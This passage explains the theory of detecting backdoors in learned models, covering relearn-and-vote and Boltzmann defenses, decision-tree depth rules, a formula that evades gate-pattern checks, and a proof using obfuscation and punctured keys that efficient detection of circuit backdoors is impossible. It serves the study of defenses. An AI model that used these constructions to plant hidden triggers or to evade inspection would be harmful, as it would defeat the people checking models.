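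exp(2mε) × (average of |h − f| when h is drawn around f).

The first factor measures how much the attacker can influence the draw, and it grows with m. The second measures how inaccurate the neighbors are without an attack. It falls as m grows, and with a suitable prior it is at most a constant times (d/m)·log(m/d). The next table shows the trade-off for d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, with that constant set to 1 for illustration.

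| Inverse temperature m | Attacker's factor | Inaccuracy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| 5,000 | 2.7 | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| 10,000 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 5.1% |
| 20,000 | 55 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 50,000 | 22,000 | 0.2% | above 100% |

Christiano and colleagues set m = 1/ε, which gives a confidence of at least 1 − O(dε·log(1/(dε))), where O(·) means "at most a constant times". Compared with relearning and voting, the failure bound has an extra logarithmic factor, about 6.9 in this example, because a Boltzmann draw never rules out a function completely. It behaves like a learner whose m examples contain some noise, so its predictions are less certain than those of a learner that treats every label as correct. Christiano and colleagues also prove that the bound on inaccuracy can't be improved in general, so removing the logarithm would take a different argument.

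If the clean function is drawn at random from P, this bound holds on average for any prior P. Against an attacker who picks the worst f, the defender needs a prior that spreads its probability widely. The defender can sample from one such prior by drawing m inputs from D, picking one of their possible labelings uniformly at random, and taking any function in F that fits it. To test how well the method suits a particular model, the defender can measure how far functions drawn around f' typically are from f'. As long as mε is small, the corresponding distance for the unseen clean function can't be much larger.

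Despite the weaker bound, Christiano and colleagues consider this approach more promising for real backdoors. It needs only one draw, whereas the voting strategy has to relearn the function on the order of log(1/(dε)) times. For a neural network, a defender might approximate the draw by adding random noise to the suspect model's weights instead of training from scratch. They also hope such methods could detect anomalies that were already present in f, or that don't resemble a small change made for a random trigger. These are expectations, and the theorem doesn't cover the noisy-weights approximation.

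### Running time and the size of real networks

The theorem places no limit on the defender's time, and the one-inclusion method takes exponential time, according to Christiano and colleagues. For d = 10 and m = 2,001, the graph can have about 3 × 10^26 labelings, and the defender has to find suitable directions for all the connections between them. For classes with an efficient learner, using that learner instead gives a polynomial-time defense.

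A further problem is that neural networks have an enormous VC dimension. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proved that networks with W weights, L layers and the most common activation function can have a VC dimension of order WL·log W. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proved an upper bound of order LW·log(TW) on the VC dimension of transformers, the architecture of today's language models, where T is the length of the input. The proof covers a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in the text.

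For a billion weights, 30 layers and inputs of 10,000 tokens, that expression comes to about 9 × 10^11 if the unknown constant is 1. A simpler count gives a lower figure. If each weight is stored in 16 bits, the architecture can compute at most 2^(16 billion) different functions, so it can't shatter more than 16 billion inputs. Even with d = 16 billion, the guarantee is empty unless the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in 480 billion, and each vote would then need about 96 billion examples.

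These figures come from worst-case bounds, and real learning usually goes much better. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) notes that standard bounds for language models such as GPT-2 typically allow error rates above 100%, although the models do well on new text. Tighter bounds exist, but *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the best-known ones for large language models apply to compressed or otherwise modified versions of the networks.

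The Alignment Research Center argues that the defense benefits whenever learning works better in practice than the theory predicts, because the defense uses learning. The proof supports this because it uses the VC dimension only to bound the error of a prediction. If a practical learner has error rate e when trained on m − 1 correctly labeled examples, the same steps bound the defense's failure rate by 3e plus the voting term. An error rate of 0.1% would give a failure rate bound of about 0.3%.

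The limit on the sample size still applies. Against a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, each relearned model can use only about 200,000 examples. That may be plenty for a loan classifier with five inputs, but it is very little for relearning a large language model from scratch.

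## Is defending a class of functions easier than learning it?

The relearn-and-vote defense succeeds when the backdoor is rare compared with 1/d, but its prediction method takes exponential time. To find out what a practical defender can achieve, Christiano and colleagues add a time limit to the game. A class F of functions on n bits is *efficiently defendable* if there are a polynomial p and a detection strategy such that, for every δ > 0 and every ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ),

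- the strategy wins the backdoor game with probability at least 1 − δ, and
- it runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ.

The time limit applies only to the defender. The attacker can still compute for as long as it likes.

The definition needs an upper limit on ε because a backdoor that changes enough answers defeats every defender. If a class has VC dimension 101 and the backdoor may change one answer in 1,000, the attacker can limit even a defender with unlimited time to a 95% success rate. If the definition required success for every combination of ε and δ, it would exclude practically every class. The limit helps the defender because lowering ε restricts the attacker.

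An inverse polynomial is a sensible choice for this limit because every class with short descriptions would then be defendable if computation time didn't matter. Suppose every function in F has a description of R bits, where R grows polynomially with n. F then contains at most 2^R functions, so it can't shatter more than R inputs, and d is at most R. By the theorem on unlimited defenders, an unlimited defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ once ε is at most δ/(15R), which is an inverse polynomial. Whether F is *efficiently* defendable therefore depends only on how much computation the defense takes.

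The defender's running time must not grow with 1/ε. If a backdoor changes the answer on one input in 2^n, the defender has to detect its trigger in far fewer than 2^n steps.

### A fast learner gives a fast defense

In their Corollary 5.2, Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender replaces the slow prediction method in relearn-and-vote with the efficient learner:

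1. Run the learner on random inputs labeled by the suspect function f'. Ask for an error of at most δ/12, with a probability of failure of at most δ/12.
2. Evaluate the learned function on x'. If the labels were correct, this prediction is wrong with probability at most δ/12 + δ/12 = δ/6.
3. Repeat with fresh examples and take the majority vote as before. The number of votes r is the smallest whole number above 200·ln(1/δ).

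As before, the defender fails with probability at most three times the error of one prediction, plus ½·exp(−r/200). The first term is at most δ/2, and the choice of r keeps the second below δ/2, so the defender wins with probability above 1 − δ.

The earlier proof also required that at most a fifth of the samples contain a false label. If the learner needs k examples, this holds whenever ε is at most 1/(5k). Since k is polynomial in n and 1/δ, the defender can choose the polynomial p to guarantee this bound on ε. The defender can keep the same k for much rarer backdoors, because their ε is also below 1/(5k).

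For the income thresholds with δ = 1%, the learner has to reach an error of 1/1,200 with a failure probability of 1/1,200, which takes about 8,500 examples. The defender needs 922 votes and therefore about 7.8 million examples in total, and the guarantee covers backdoors that change at most one answer in 42,500. Such a simple class needs far fewer examples than this general recipe uses. By the leave-one-out argument, threshold rules reach the same prediction error, 1/600, with only 599 examples, and the guarantee then covers backdoors that change up to one answer in about 3,000.

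### Why the defender might have an easier job

The corollary doesn't show that a defender has to learn. A PAC learner has to produce a function that is accurate almost everywhere from random examples alone, whereas the defender is given such a function and has to judge one of its answers. *backdoors and deceptive alignment*, a set of informal reading notes on the paper, attributes any gap between defending and learning to the fact that the defender can read the function's description, can run it on inputs of its choice, and doesn't have to output a function.

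Choosing the inputs can alone make learning much easier. Goldwasser and colleagues, in their 2024 work on removing backdoors, give the example of parity functions, which output whether a secret subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. Cryptographers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from random examples if some of the labels are randomly wrong, but an algorithm that can choose its inputs learns them efficiently.

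### A class that is impossible to learn and impossible to backdoor

Christiano and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.3 that some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The proof uses a *random oracle*, an idealized function that assigns each string a fixed bit chosen by a coin flip. Each function in the class has a secret n-bit key K and, on input x, returns the oracle's output on the string formed by joining K and x. Different keys give different strings, so the class consists of 2^n independent random functions.

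Two random functions disagree on about half of all inputs. For n = 10, the class has 1,024 functions on 1,024 inputs, which gives 523,776 pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given pair disagrees on fewer than 40% of inputs with probability at most exp(−20.48), so the chance that any pair in the class disagrees that little is below 0.07%. If D is uniform and ε is small, the attacker almost certainly has no ε-valid function to choose, and the defender wins by always accepting.

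The attacker could instead concentrate D on a few inputs, and two of the functions may agree on all but one of them. But an input with probability above ε cannot be a valid trigger. If the rarer inputs have total probability at most 2δ, the attacker has a valid move in at most a 2δ fraction of rounds. A defender who always accepts loses half of those rounds, which is at most a δ fraction of all rounds.

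If the rarer inputs have a combined probability above 2δ, there must be more than 2δ/ε of them. For any given D, the probability that two given functions differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs is then below exp(2 − δ/ε). With n = 64, δ = 0.1 and ε = 1/2,000, the probability that any of the roughly 2^127 pairs of functions differ that little is below exp(−109).

Learning this class is infeasible. A learner that runs for 1.5^n steps can output fewer than 2^(1.5^n) different hypotheses, and each matches a random function on at least three quarters of the inputs with probability at most exp(−2^(n−3)). For n = 20, there are at most 2^3,325 hypotheses, and each matches with probability at most exp(−131,072).

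This count covers only hypotheses that don't call the oracle. A hypothesis that calls the oracle can be as short as the key, but the learner would first have to find the key, and in 3,325 steps it can try only about 0.3% of the roughly one million keys.

### Adding one exception

This class is an unsatisfying example of defense, since the defender wins only because the attacker has no move. Christiano and colleagues therefore extend it so that each function consists of a random function from the old class, one special input, and the output for that input.

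When D is uniform, the attacker can now always find a suitable backdoored function. Given x*, it keeps the same key, makes x* the special input, and sets the output there to the opposite of the clean function's output. The new function differs from the clean one only on x* and possibly on the old special input, which is at most 2/2^n of all inputs.

The defender reads the function's description and rejects if x' is the special input. For n = 10, a random clean input is the special one with probability 1/1,024. In the backdoored case, the attacker has to keep the clean function's key, because functions with other keys differ too much from the clean function. Unless x* is already the clean function's special input, the attacker can change the answer on x* only by making x* the special input. The defender therefore wins with probability at least 1,023/1,024.

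If D isn't uniform, the defender also needs to draw some examples and accept if x' is among them. Otherwise an attacker could give the clean function's special input a high probability and cause constant false alarms.

Learning remains infeasible, because one exception hardly changes a random function. The example therefore has a real backdoor, a fast defense and no fast learner, but it is artificial. Anyone can see from the description which input is special, and the random oracle doesn't exist. A fixed table of coin flips could replace the oracle, but it would need 2^(2n) entries, which is about 137 gigabytes for n = 20 and 2^128 bits for n = 64.

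### Decision trees

A more natural example is the *decision tree*. Each internal node tests one of the n input bits and sends the input left or right, until the input reaches a leaf with the answer 0 or 1. A bank could use such a tree to approve or refuse loans, with yes-or-no facts about each applicant as the input bits. The size s of a tree is its number of leaves.

Christiano and colleagues assume that D is uniform, so each bit is an independent fair coin flip. They prove (Theorem 6.1) that trees of polynomial size then have a defense that takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. It draws no random examples:

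1. Follow x' through the suspect tree to its leaf.
2. Count the different bits that the tree asks about along the way. This number is the depth k.
3. Reject if 2^−k is at most δ/s. Otherwise accept.

The guarantee holds for ε < δ²/s². The proof uses the fact that a leaf at depth k fixes k bits, so a random input reaches it with probability 2^−k.

Suppose the tree has at most s = 16 leaves and δ = 0.1. Then δ/s is 0.00625, which lies between 2^−8 and 2^−7, so the defender rejects at depth 8 or more. The backdoor may change a fraction of the answers smaller than δ²/s² ≈ 0.000039.

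When the pair is clean, a random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 8 or more with probability at most 0.00625. There are at most 16 such leaves, so the defender wrongly rejects with probability at most 0.1. The true rate can be much lower. For example, if the 16 leaves branch off a single long path, only 2^−7 of inputs, or 0.8%, reach depth 8.

*The backdoored pair.* The attacker chose the clean tree before the draw of x*, so by the same calculation, x* reaches a leaf of depth at most 7 in that tree with probability at least 0.9. Suppose it does, and suppose x* also reaches a leaf of depth at most 7 in the backdoored tree. The two paths together would test at most 14 different bits, so at least 2^−14 ≈ 0.000061 of all inputs would match x* on those bits and reach the same two leaves. The trees give different answers on x*, so they would differ on all these inputs, which is more than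 the permitted 0.000039. Therefore, when x* reaches a leaf of depth at most 7 in the clean tree, its leaf in the backdoored tree must have a depth of at least 8, and the defender rejects.

The general proof is the same with δ/s in place of 0.00625. If the clean leaf has probability above δ/s and the overlap of the two leaves has probability at most ε, the backdoored leaf has probability below ε/(δ/s), which is less than δ/s.

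| Leaves s | Allowed failure δ | Reject from depth | Backdoor must change fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.1 | 8 | 1 answer in 25,600 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 11 | 1 in 2.56 million |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 17 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 20 | 1 in a trillion |

A backdoor needs a deep leaf because a shallow leaf affects too many inputs. A small tree can have deep leaves, but random inputs rarely reach them.

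To make failure ten times less likely with the faster defense, the defender needs the backdoor to be a hundred times rarer, whereas ten times rarer is enough for relearn-and-vote with unlimited time.

### How this compares with learning trees

As far as Christiano and colleagues knew, it was an open question whether an efficient algorithm can learn polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) cites algorithms that take time n^O(log(s/e)), where e is the permitted error. For n = 100, s = 100 and e = 0.1, this is about 10^20 steps if the logarithm is to base 2 and the hidden constant is 1. The exponent grows with s, so these algorithms don't run in polynomial time.

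A learner that can choose its inputs does much better. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) credits Kushilevitz and Mansour with an algorithm that learns trees in time polynomial in n, s and 1/e under the uniform distribution. The defender holds the tree, so it can evaluate the tree on whatever inputs the algorithm chooses and use the algorithm in relearn-and-vote. Decision trees were therefore efficiently defendable under the uniform distribution even without the depth rule.

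The theorem's contribution is the speed of the defense. The learning algorithms generally evaluate the function at least a number of times proportional to n, whereas the depth rule follows one input down one path. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the defense is substantially faster than any possible learner for this class if seeing an example takes about as long as evaluating a tree.

### Why the proof needs the uniform distribution

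The overlap argument requires that any two shallow leaves that share one input share many inputs. This is true if the input bits are independent and uniformly random, but can fail if they are correlated.

Suppose an input has 1,000 bits. The first is a fair coin flip, and each of the others is a copy of it that is independently wrong with probability 0.002. The clean tree outputs the first bit. With probability about 86%, at least one copy in x* is wrong, in which case the attacker supplies a tree that outputs a wrong copy instead. The two trees differ on 0.2% of inputs, which is below the theorem's limit of 0.25% for trees with two leaves and δ = 0.1. But every leaf in both trees has depth 1, so the depth rule accepts the trigger.

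This breaks the depth rule but doesn't prove that correlated inputs make trees impossible to defend. If ε is far below 1/1,000, x* will rarely contain a wrong copy, so the attack will usually fail. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar methods would give fast defenses for other functions that are constant on large regions, perhaps even when the distribution isn't uniform.

A defense for decision trees that works under every distribution would be valuable because trees appear to be harder to learn when the distribution is arbitrary. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) derives lower bounds on the time needed to learn from random examples under arbitrary distributions. The bounds assume that learning with errors, a standard problem in lattice cryptography, is very hard. If polynomial-size trees can't be learned efficiently in this setting,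 an efficient defense would make them a natural example of a class that is easier to defend than to learn.

### What makes a defense mechanistic

Relearn-and-vote uses the suspect function only as a source of labels, so it needs only black-box access. The depth rule runs the tree only on x' and examines how the tree reaches its answer. Christiano and colleagues call a defense that exploits the function's structure in this way *mechanistic*.

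Such a defense depends on how the function is represented. Any function on n bits can be written as a full tree with 2^n leaves, all at depth n, so depth can't distinguish one input from another. The limit on the number of leaves rules this out, because most inputs to a small tree reach shallow leaves.

The reading notes in *backdoors and deceptive alignment* work out an even simpler case, in which each function is a single AND gate. The gate reads some of the input bits, possibly after flipping some of them, and outputs 1 only if all the resulting bits are 1. If D is uniform and a gate reads k bits, any different gate that reads at least k bits disagrees with it on at least 2^−(k+1) of inputs. For k ≤ 8, this is at least 1/512, which is more than ε = 1/1,000, so an ε-valid change is possible only between gates that read at least nine bits.

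A gate with at least nine inputs outputs 1 on a random x* with probability at most 1/512. On x*, the clean gate therefore almost certainly outputs 0, and the backdoored gate has to output 1. The defender rejects if a gate with at least nine inputs outputs 1, and wins with probability at least 511/512.

### A backdoor that leaves no unusual gate

This suggests a defense for larger formulas built from AND and OR gates. The defender could run the formula on x', note which pattern of 0s and 1s enters each gate, and reject x' if any gate receives a pattern that is very rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this defense, and Christiano and colleagues include it in their paper.

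For four bits, the clean function is f = x4 AND x3. The backdoored formula is

f* = ((x1 OR (x4 AND x2)) AND x2 OR (x4 AND x3)) AND x3.

Multiplying out the brackets simplifies f* to (x1 AND x2 AND x3) OR (x4 AND x3). This differs from f only when the first three bits are 1 and x4 is 0, so the trigger is 1110, on which f gives 0 and f* gives 1. The next table traces the trigger through the six gates of the original formula for f*.

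| Gate | Pattern on the trigger | Random inputs that give this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| g1 = x4 AND x2 | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| g2 = x1 OR g1 | 1, 0 | 3/8 |
| g3 = g2 AND x2 | 1, 1 | 3/8 |
| g4 = x4 AND x3 | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| g5 = g3 OR g4 | 1, 0 | 1/4 |
| g6 = g5 AND x3 | 1, 1 | 5/16 |

With four bits the trigger isn't rare either, but the construction extends to any number of bits by repeating the same three gates. For n = 21, the trigger is twenty 1s followed by a 0, which is one input in about two million. Each gate still receives every possible pattern on at least an eighth of random inputs, so the defender has no reason to reject.

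In the longer formula, the gates pass along a 1 that usually appears on ordinary inputs because the last bit is 1, but appears on the trigger because all the earlier bits are 1. The next gate receives a 1 in both cases, so you can't tell the cause from its input pattern.

The multiplied-out version does reveal it. For n = 21, that version contains the subformula "x1 to x20 are all 1", which is true for only about one in a million random inputs. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that a defender might rewrite the formula before inspecting it. Multiplying out every bracket won't work in general, since a product of 50 two-term brackets expands into 2^50 terms.

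A defender could also compare values that don't meet at the same gate. In Read's formula, a last bit of 0 and an output of 1 occur together only on the trigger. Checking all pairs of values this way is feasible but isn't guaranteed to catch other backdoors. Checking all the values at once is useless because every input then produces a unique, and therefore rare, pattern.

### Two open questions

Christiano and colleagues leave open two questions about the gap between defending and learning. As of December 2026, no published proof seems to have settled either.

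*Can a class of ordinary programs replace the random oracle?* Conjecture 5.4 states that if one-way functions exist, some class of polynomial-time functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The obvious candidates are *pseudorandom functions*, which cryptographers can build from any one-way function. A pseudorandom function is an efficient program with a short secret key, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin flips. An efficient learner couldn't predict these outputs, since successful predictions would distinguish them from coin flips.

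The difficulty is on the defender's side, because the oracle proof needs functions with different keys to differ on many inputs. Pseudorandomness only describes functions with randomly chosen keys, so particular pairs of keys can still give almost identical functions. For example, part of the key could specify one input on which the program reverses its answer. The program would still be pseudorandom, since a tester would practically never find that input, but the attacker could move the exception to x* by changing that part of the key.

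*backdoors and deceptive alignment* raises the idea of pseudorandom functions where any two keys give functions that are at least a minimum distance apart. A minimum distance under the uniform distribution wouldn't be enough to adapt the oracle proof directly, because the attacker chooses D and could concentrate it on inputs where the functions rarely differ. Christiano and colleagues still think adapting their proof "might not be too challenging".

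Christiano and colleagues leave open whether shallow circuits are efficiently defendable (Question 7.1). These are Boolean circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows only like log n, and they compute the same functions as Boolean formulas of polynomial size, such as Read's. This class isn't efficiently PAC learnable if discrete cube roots are hard to compute, meaning that nobody can efficiently recover x from the remainder of x³ after division by a large number whose prime factors are secret. An efficient defense for these circuits would be the natural example that Christiano and colleagues are looking for. Proving that no such defense exists is also difficult, because their impossibility proof for general circuits relies on obfuscation and doesn't settle the case of shallow ones.

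Both the depth rule and the special-input check work because the description shows how the function reaches its answer. Read's formula shows that even a small formula can hide this from a simple check, though his formula isn't shallow, since its depth grows in proportion to n. The Alignment Research Center singles out whether mechanistic defenses exist as an open problem it would like others to work on.

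A later post, *safe distillation with a powerful untrusted ai*, changes the game so that the defender can handle every class of polynomial-size circuits. The defender can query the clean function during a test phase and can question an AI that has unlimited computing power but may lie. The trigger is a uniformly random input. The defense works as follows:

1. Label n³ random inputs with the clean function.
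2. Ask the AI how many functions in the class fit all these labels, and require an interactive proof, a series of questions and answers that would almost certainly expose a false claim.
3. For each later input, ask the AI to prove that more than 99% of the fitting functions agree with the suspect model's answer. Flag the input if the proof fails.

With that many labels, almost surely every function that fits them is wrong on less than 1/n of inputs. For large n, nearly all of these functions therefore give the clean answer on a random trigger. If the suspect model gives a different answer, the AI can't prove the required agreement. The defender runs in polynomial time because the AI does the exponential-time computation. This doesn't settle Question 7.1, because the defender in the original game has neither the AI's help nor labels from the clean function.

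## Why does obfuscation defeat the defender?

For both the special-input check and the depth rule for decision trees, the defender relies on reading the function's description. An attacker who can scramble the description without changing the function takes this advantage away. Christiano and colleagues proved that if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable (Theorem 5.5). A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and polynomial-size circuits can perform any computation that takes a polynomial number of steps.

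In the proof, the distribution D is uniform and the attacker uses the smallest possible backdoor, with f* differing from f on only one of the 2^n inputs. Even so, every polynomial-time defender strategy wins with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount. Requiring a small ε, as the definition of efficient defendability allows, doesn't help the defender, because 2^−n eventually falls below every inverse polynomial.

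Obfuscation defeats the defender even though the defender has the trigger. With the directly modified model that Goldwasser and colleagues described in 2022, the defender could check a given input by reading the model's description, but obfuscation prevents that check too.

### Hiding how a program computes

*Indistinguishability obfuscation* (iO) is an efficient randomized procedure that rewrites a program without changing what it computes. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no polynomial-time tester can distinguish a rewritten copy of one from a rewritten copy of the other.

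Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan give a small example in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants*. One program squares x and y, then subtracts the second square from the first. Another computes x + y and x − y, then multiplies them. Both take three operations and output x² − y². After obfuscation, nobody can efficiently determine which method a program uses.

With unlimited time and space, an obfuscator could print a table of the program's output for every input. Two programs that compute the same function have the same table, so the table reveals nothing about the method. But the table for a function with a 64-bit input has 2^64 rows, or about 18 billion billion. An iO procedure has to hide the method almost as well while producing a program only polynomially larger than the original.

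An ideal obfuscator would reveal nothing that a user couldn't learn by running the program, and it would make Theorem 5.5 much easier to prove. But a team that included Boaz Barak and Amit Sahai proved in 2001 that no procedure can obfuscate every program this well. Vitalik Buterin explains in *Obfuscation* (2026) that someone who has the code can do more than query it. For example, they can run the program on its own code.

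The same team defined indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a weaker goal that this impossibility result does not rule out, but iO gives no guarantee about two programs that differ on even one input. A clean function and a backdoored one always differ on the trigger, so the attacker needs a second tool.

### A key with one value missing

That tool is a *puncturable pseudorandom function*, a pseudorandom function whose owner can puncture the secret key K at any input x*. The punctured key gives the function's value everywhere except at x*. To someone with only the punctured key, the value at x* looks random, even if they know x*.

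A standard construction uses a pseudorandom generator that turns one seed into two new seeds, left and right. The key K is the starting seed. On the input 101, the function applies the generator three times, keeping the right seed, then the left, then the right, and outputs the first bit of the last seed. Each of the eight three-bit inputs leads to its own final seed.

To cut the key at 101, the owner replaces K with three other seeds:

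- the seed reached by 0, which gives the values on the four inputs that begin with 0
- the seed reached by 11, which gives the values on 110 and 111
- the seed reached by 100, which gives the value on 100.

These seeds cover seven of the eight inputs. The generator produces the seeds for 100 and 101 as two halves of one output, but that output looks random, so knowing the seed for 100 doesn't help anybody predict the seed for 101. For inputs that are 100 bits long, the cut key consists of 100 seeds.

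Cryptographers can build such generators from any one-way function. This is the only reason why the theorem assumes that one-way functions exist.

### The attack and the proof

Let C_K be a circuit that computes a puncturable pseudorandom function with an n-bit key K and outputs one bit. The attacker plays as follows:

1. Choose the uniform distribution and a random key K. The clean function f is an obfuscated copy of C_K.
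2. Wait for the random trigger x*, then cut the key at x*.
3. Write a program that uses the cut key on every input except x*. On x*, it outputs a fixed bit, the opposite of C_K(x*). The backdoored function f* is an obfuscated copy of this program.

The two functions differ only on x*, so f* is ε-valid for ε = 2^−n. Both circuits have polynomial size because the obfuscator is efficient. As in the attack on a shattered set, the attacker can replace the random choice of f with a fixed one that is at least as bad for the defender.

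Christiano and colleagues have to show that no efficient defender can distinguish (f, x) from (f*, x*). They use a *hybrid argument*, which connects the two pairs through intermediate pairs and shows that each change is undetectable. The argument needs one more function, g, which the attacker never delivers. The program for g is the same as the one for f*, except that the fixed bit is the correct value C_K(x*).

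| Pair | Key in the program | Answer on the given input | Why the change from the row above is undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| (f, x) | whole | right | |
| (f, x*) | whole | right | x and x* are both random draws |
| (g, x*) | cut at x* | right | iO |
| (f*, x*) | cut at x* | wrong | the cut key hides the missing value |

*From x to x\*.* This step needs no cryptography. The attacker chose f before x\* was drawn, so x\* is, like x, a random input independent of f, and the two pairs have exactly the same distribution.

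The step from f to g relies on the two functions agreeing on every input, including x*. If the attacker pads the program for f with useless gates until it's as large as the program for g, iO makes the obfuscated copies indistinguishable. The defender also knows x*, the input that the program for g treats separately, so the proof needs iO to hold even against someone who has side information about how the two programs were made. *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025) defines iO in this form.

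The function itself changes only in the step from g to f*. Suppose a strategy accepts (g, x*) 60% of the time and (f*, x*) 40% of the time. Somebody with the cut key and x* could use it to test whether an unknown bit is C_K(x*) or a coin flip. They would write the bit into the program, obfuscate the program and run the strategy on it. If the bit is C_K(x*), the result is g, and the strategy accepts 60% of the time. If the bit is a coin flip, the result is equally likely to be g or f*, so the strategy accepts 50% of the time. The cut key is supposed to make such a difference impossible. This contradiction requires the test to be fast, which is why the theorem assumes an efficient obfuscator.

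Each of the three changes shifts the defender's acceptance rate by at most a negligible amount, so their combined effect is also negligible. A strategy that accepts 99% of clean pairs therefore also accepts about 99% of backdoored pairs and wins only about half the time. Random examples don't help, since the defender could already generate them by drawing uniform inputs and labeling them with f'.

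The cut key matters only for the proof. The attacker could instead obfuscate a program that contains the whole key and an exception at x*. That program computes the same function as f*, so iO hides it equally well. Without obfuscation, the special-input check would catch it immediately.

### Why an unlimited defender still wins

The theorem about defenders with unlimited compute also covers these circuits. By the earlier bound for classes with R-bit descriptions, relearning and voting fails with probability at most 15R/2^n. For n = 100 and descriptions of a trillion bits, this is about 10^−17, while an efficient defender fails half the time in the same game.

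Obfuscation defeats the defender by making the key infeasible to find. A defender who knows how the attacker builds C_K could in principle label 100,000 random inputs with the suspect function, find a key that fits all the labels, and compare C_K(x') with f'(x'). With 100-bit keys, any key that fits will almost certainly give the clean answer on more than 99.9% of inputs, so the labels contain practically all the information the defender needs. But there are 2^100 keys, far too many to try. A defender who already had the uncut key could skip the search.

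### How far the result reaches

Theorem 5.5 also applies to any larger class that contains these circuits. Neural networks can simulate logic gates, so no efficient strategy can defend the class of all polynomial-size networks. Smaller classes can still be defendable. Decision trees, for example, are defendable under the uniform distribution. The attack works only on classes that can represent both a pseudorandom function and its obfuscated form.

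The clean function in the proof is very unlike a useful model, because its outputs look like coin flips. The attack depends on this unpredictability, since relearn-and-vote uses only the suspect function's outputs, which obfuscation doesn't change. If a practical learner can predict the clean classifier's outputs with an error rate of 1%, the earlier bound still gives the defender a win rate of about 97% against a sufficiently rare backdoor, however well the attacker hides the code. An attacker could make a mostly ordinary classifier behave pseudorandomly on a few inputs, but the backdoor would then be safe from relearning only if its trigger were among those inputs.

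The clean function is also obfuscated, so a bank that expects a readable model could refuse any obfuscated one, whether or not it contains a backdoor. The same issue arises in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), where Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues extended iO-based results to neural networks. They proved that, if iO and one-way functions exist, a supplier who obfuscates every model before delivery can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights reveals. They argue that honest companies have good reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. Bogdanov and colleagues consider these honest models contrived, because each of them must contain obfuscated circuits.

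The theorem also doesn't show that training produces such circuits. Christiano and colleagues think their construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training. An attacker who can only change data labels can't install it either, because a model can pick up from labels only what its training algorithm can learn.

If one-way functions and efficient iO both exist, the theorem rules out a fast defense that works for every circuit. A practical defense therefore has to exploit some extra condition, such as a restricted class of circuits, a learnable clean function or knowledge of how the supplier made the model.

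### Does indistinguishability obfuscation exist?

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all of modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem has to assume them separately because iO doesn't guarantee them. *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Lu, Mazor and colleagues) notes that iO would exist, without making programs any larger, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. No function would then be one-way, and the defender could quickly find a key that fits the labels.

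The evidence for iO is more recent. Researchers proposed the first plausible construction in 2013, and for several years afterwards others kept breaking new proposals. Every construction before 2020 relied on a hardness assumption that its designers had made up for the purpose, and several of those assumptions turned out to be false, according to Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*. They proved that iO exists if four problems are hard, all of which cryptographers had introduced for other purposes:

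- *Learning with errors*: tell a system of linear equations with a small error in every equation from random numbers.
- *Learning parity with noise over large fields*: do the same when only a few equations contain errors, but those errors can be of any size.
- *A very simple pseudorandom generator*: tell the generator's output from coin flips, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits.
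- *A Diffie–Hellman problem in groups with a bilinear map*: given a generator g and the elements g^x and g^y, tell g^xy from a random element. Certain elliptic curves provide such groups, and the bilinear map is an extra operation that combines elements from two of them.

The problems must be *subexponentially* hard, meaning that they resist even attackers whose running time grows like 2^(λ^c) for some constant c above 0, where λ measures the size of the problem. This is a stronger assumption than cryptographers usually make. Jain and Jin explain in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence* that the security proofs of all known general constructions lose a factor exponential in the input length. For a program with 64 input bits, that factor is on the order of 2^64, and the underlying problems must be hard enough for the construction to remain secure despite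 this loss.

Later work needed fewer assumptions. In 2022, Jain and colleagues dropped the learning with errors assumption. Ragavan and colleagues then replaced the simple generator with a second version of learning parity with noise. Both constructions still use bilinear maps, as does the 2026 journal version of the original proof.

A large quantum computer could solve the problems whose hardness makes bilinear maps secure. If iO is built from these maps, the theorem does not cover a defender with such a computer. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several constructions meant to resist quantum attacks, but one of the newest depends on the hardness of a problem that its designers introduced.

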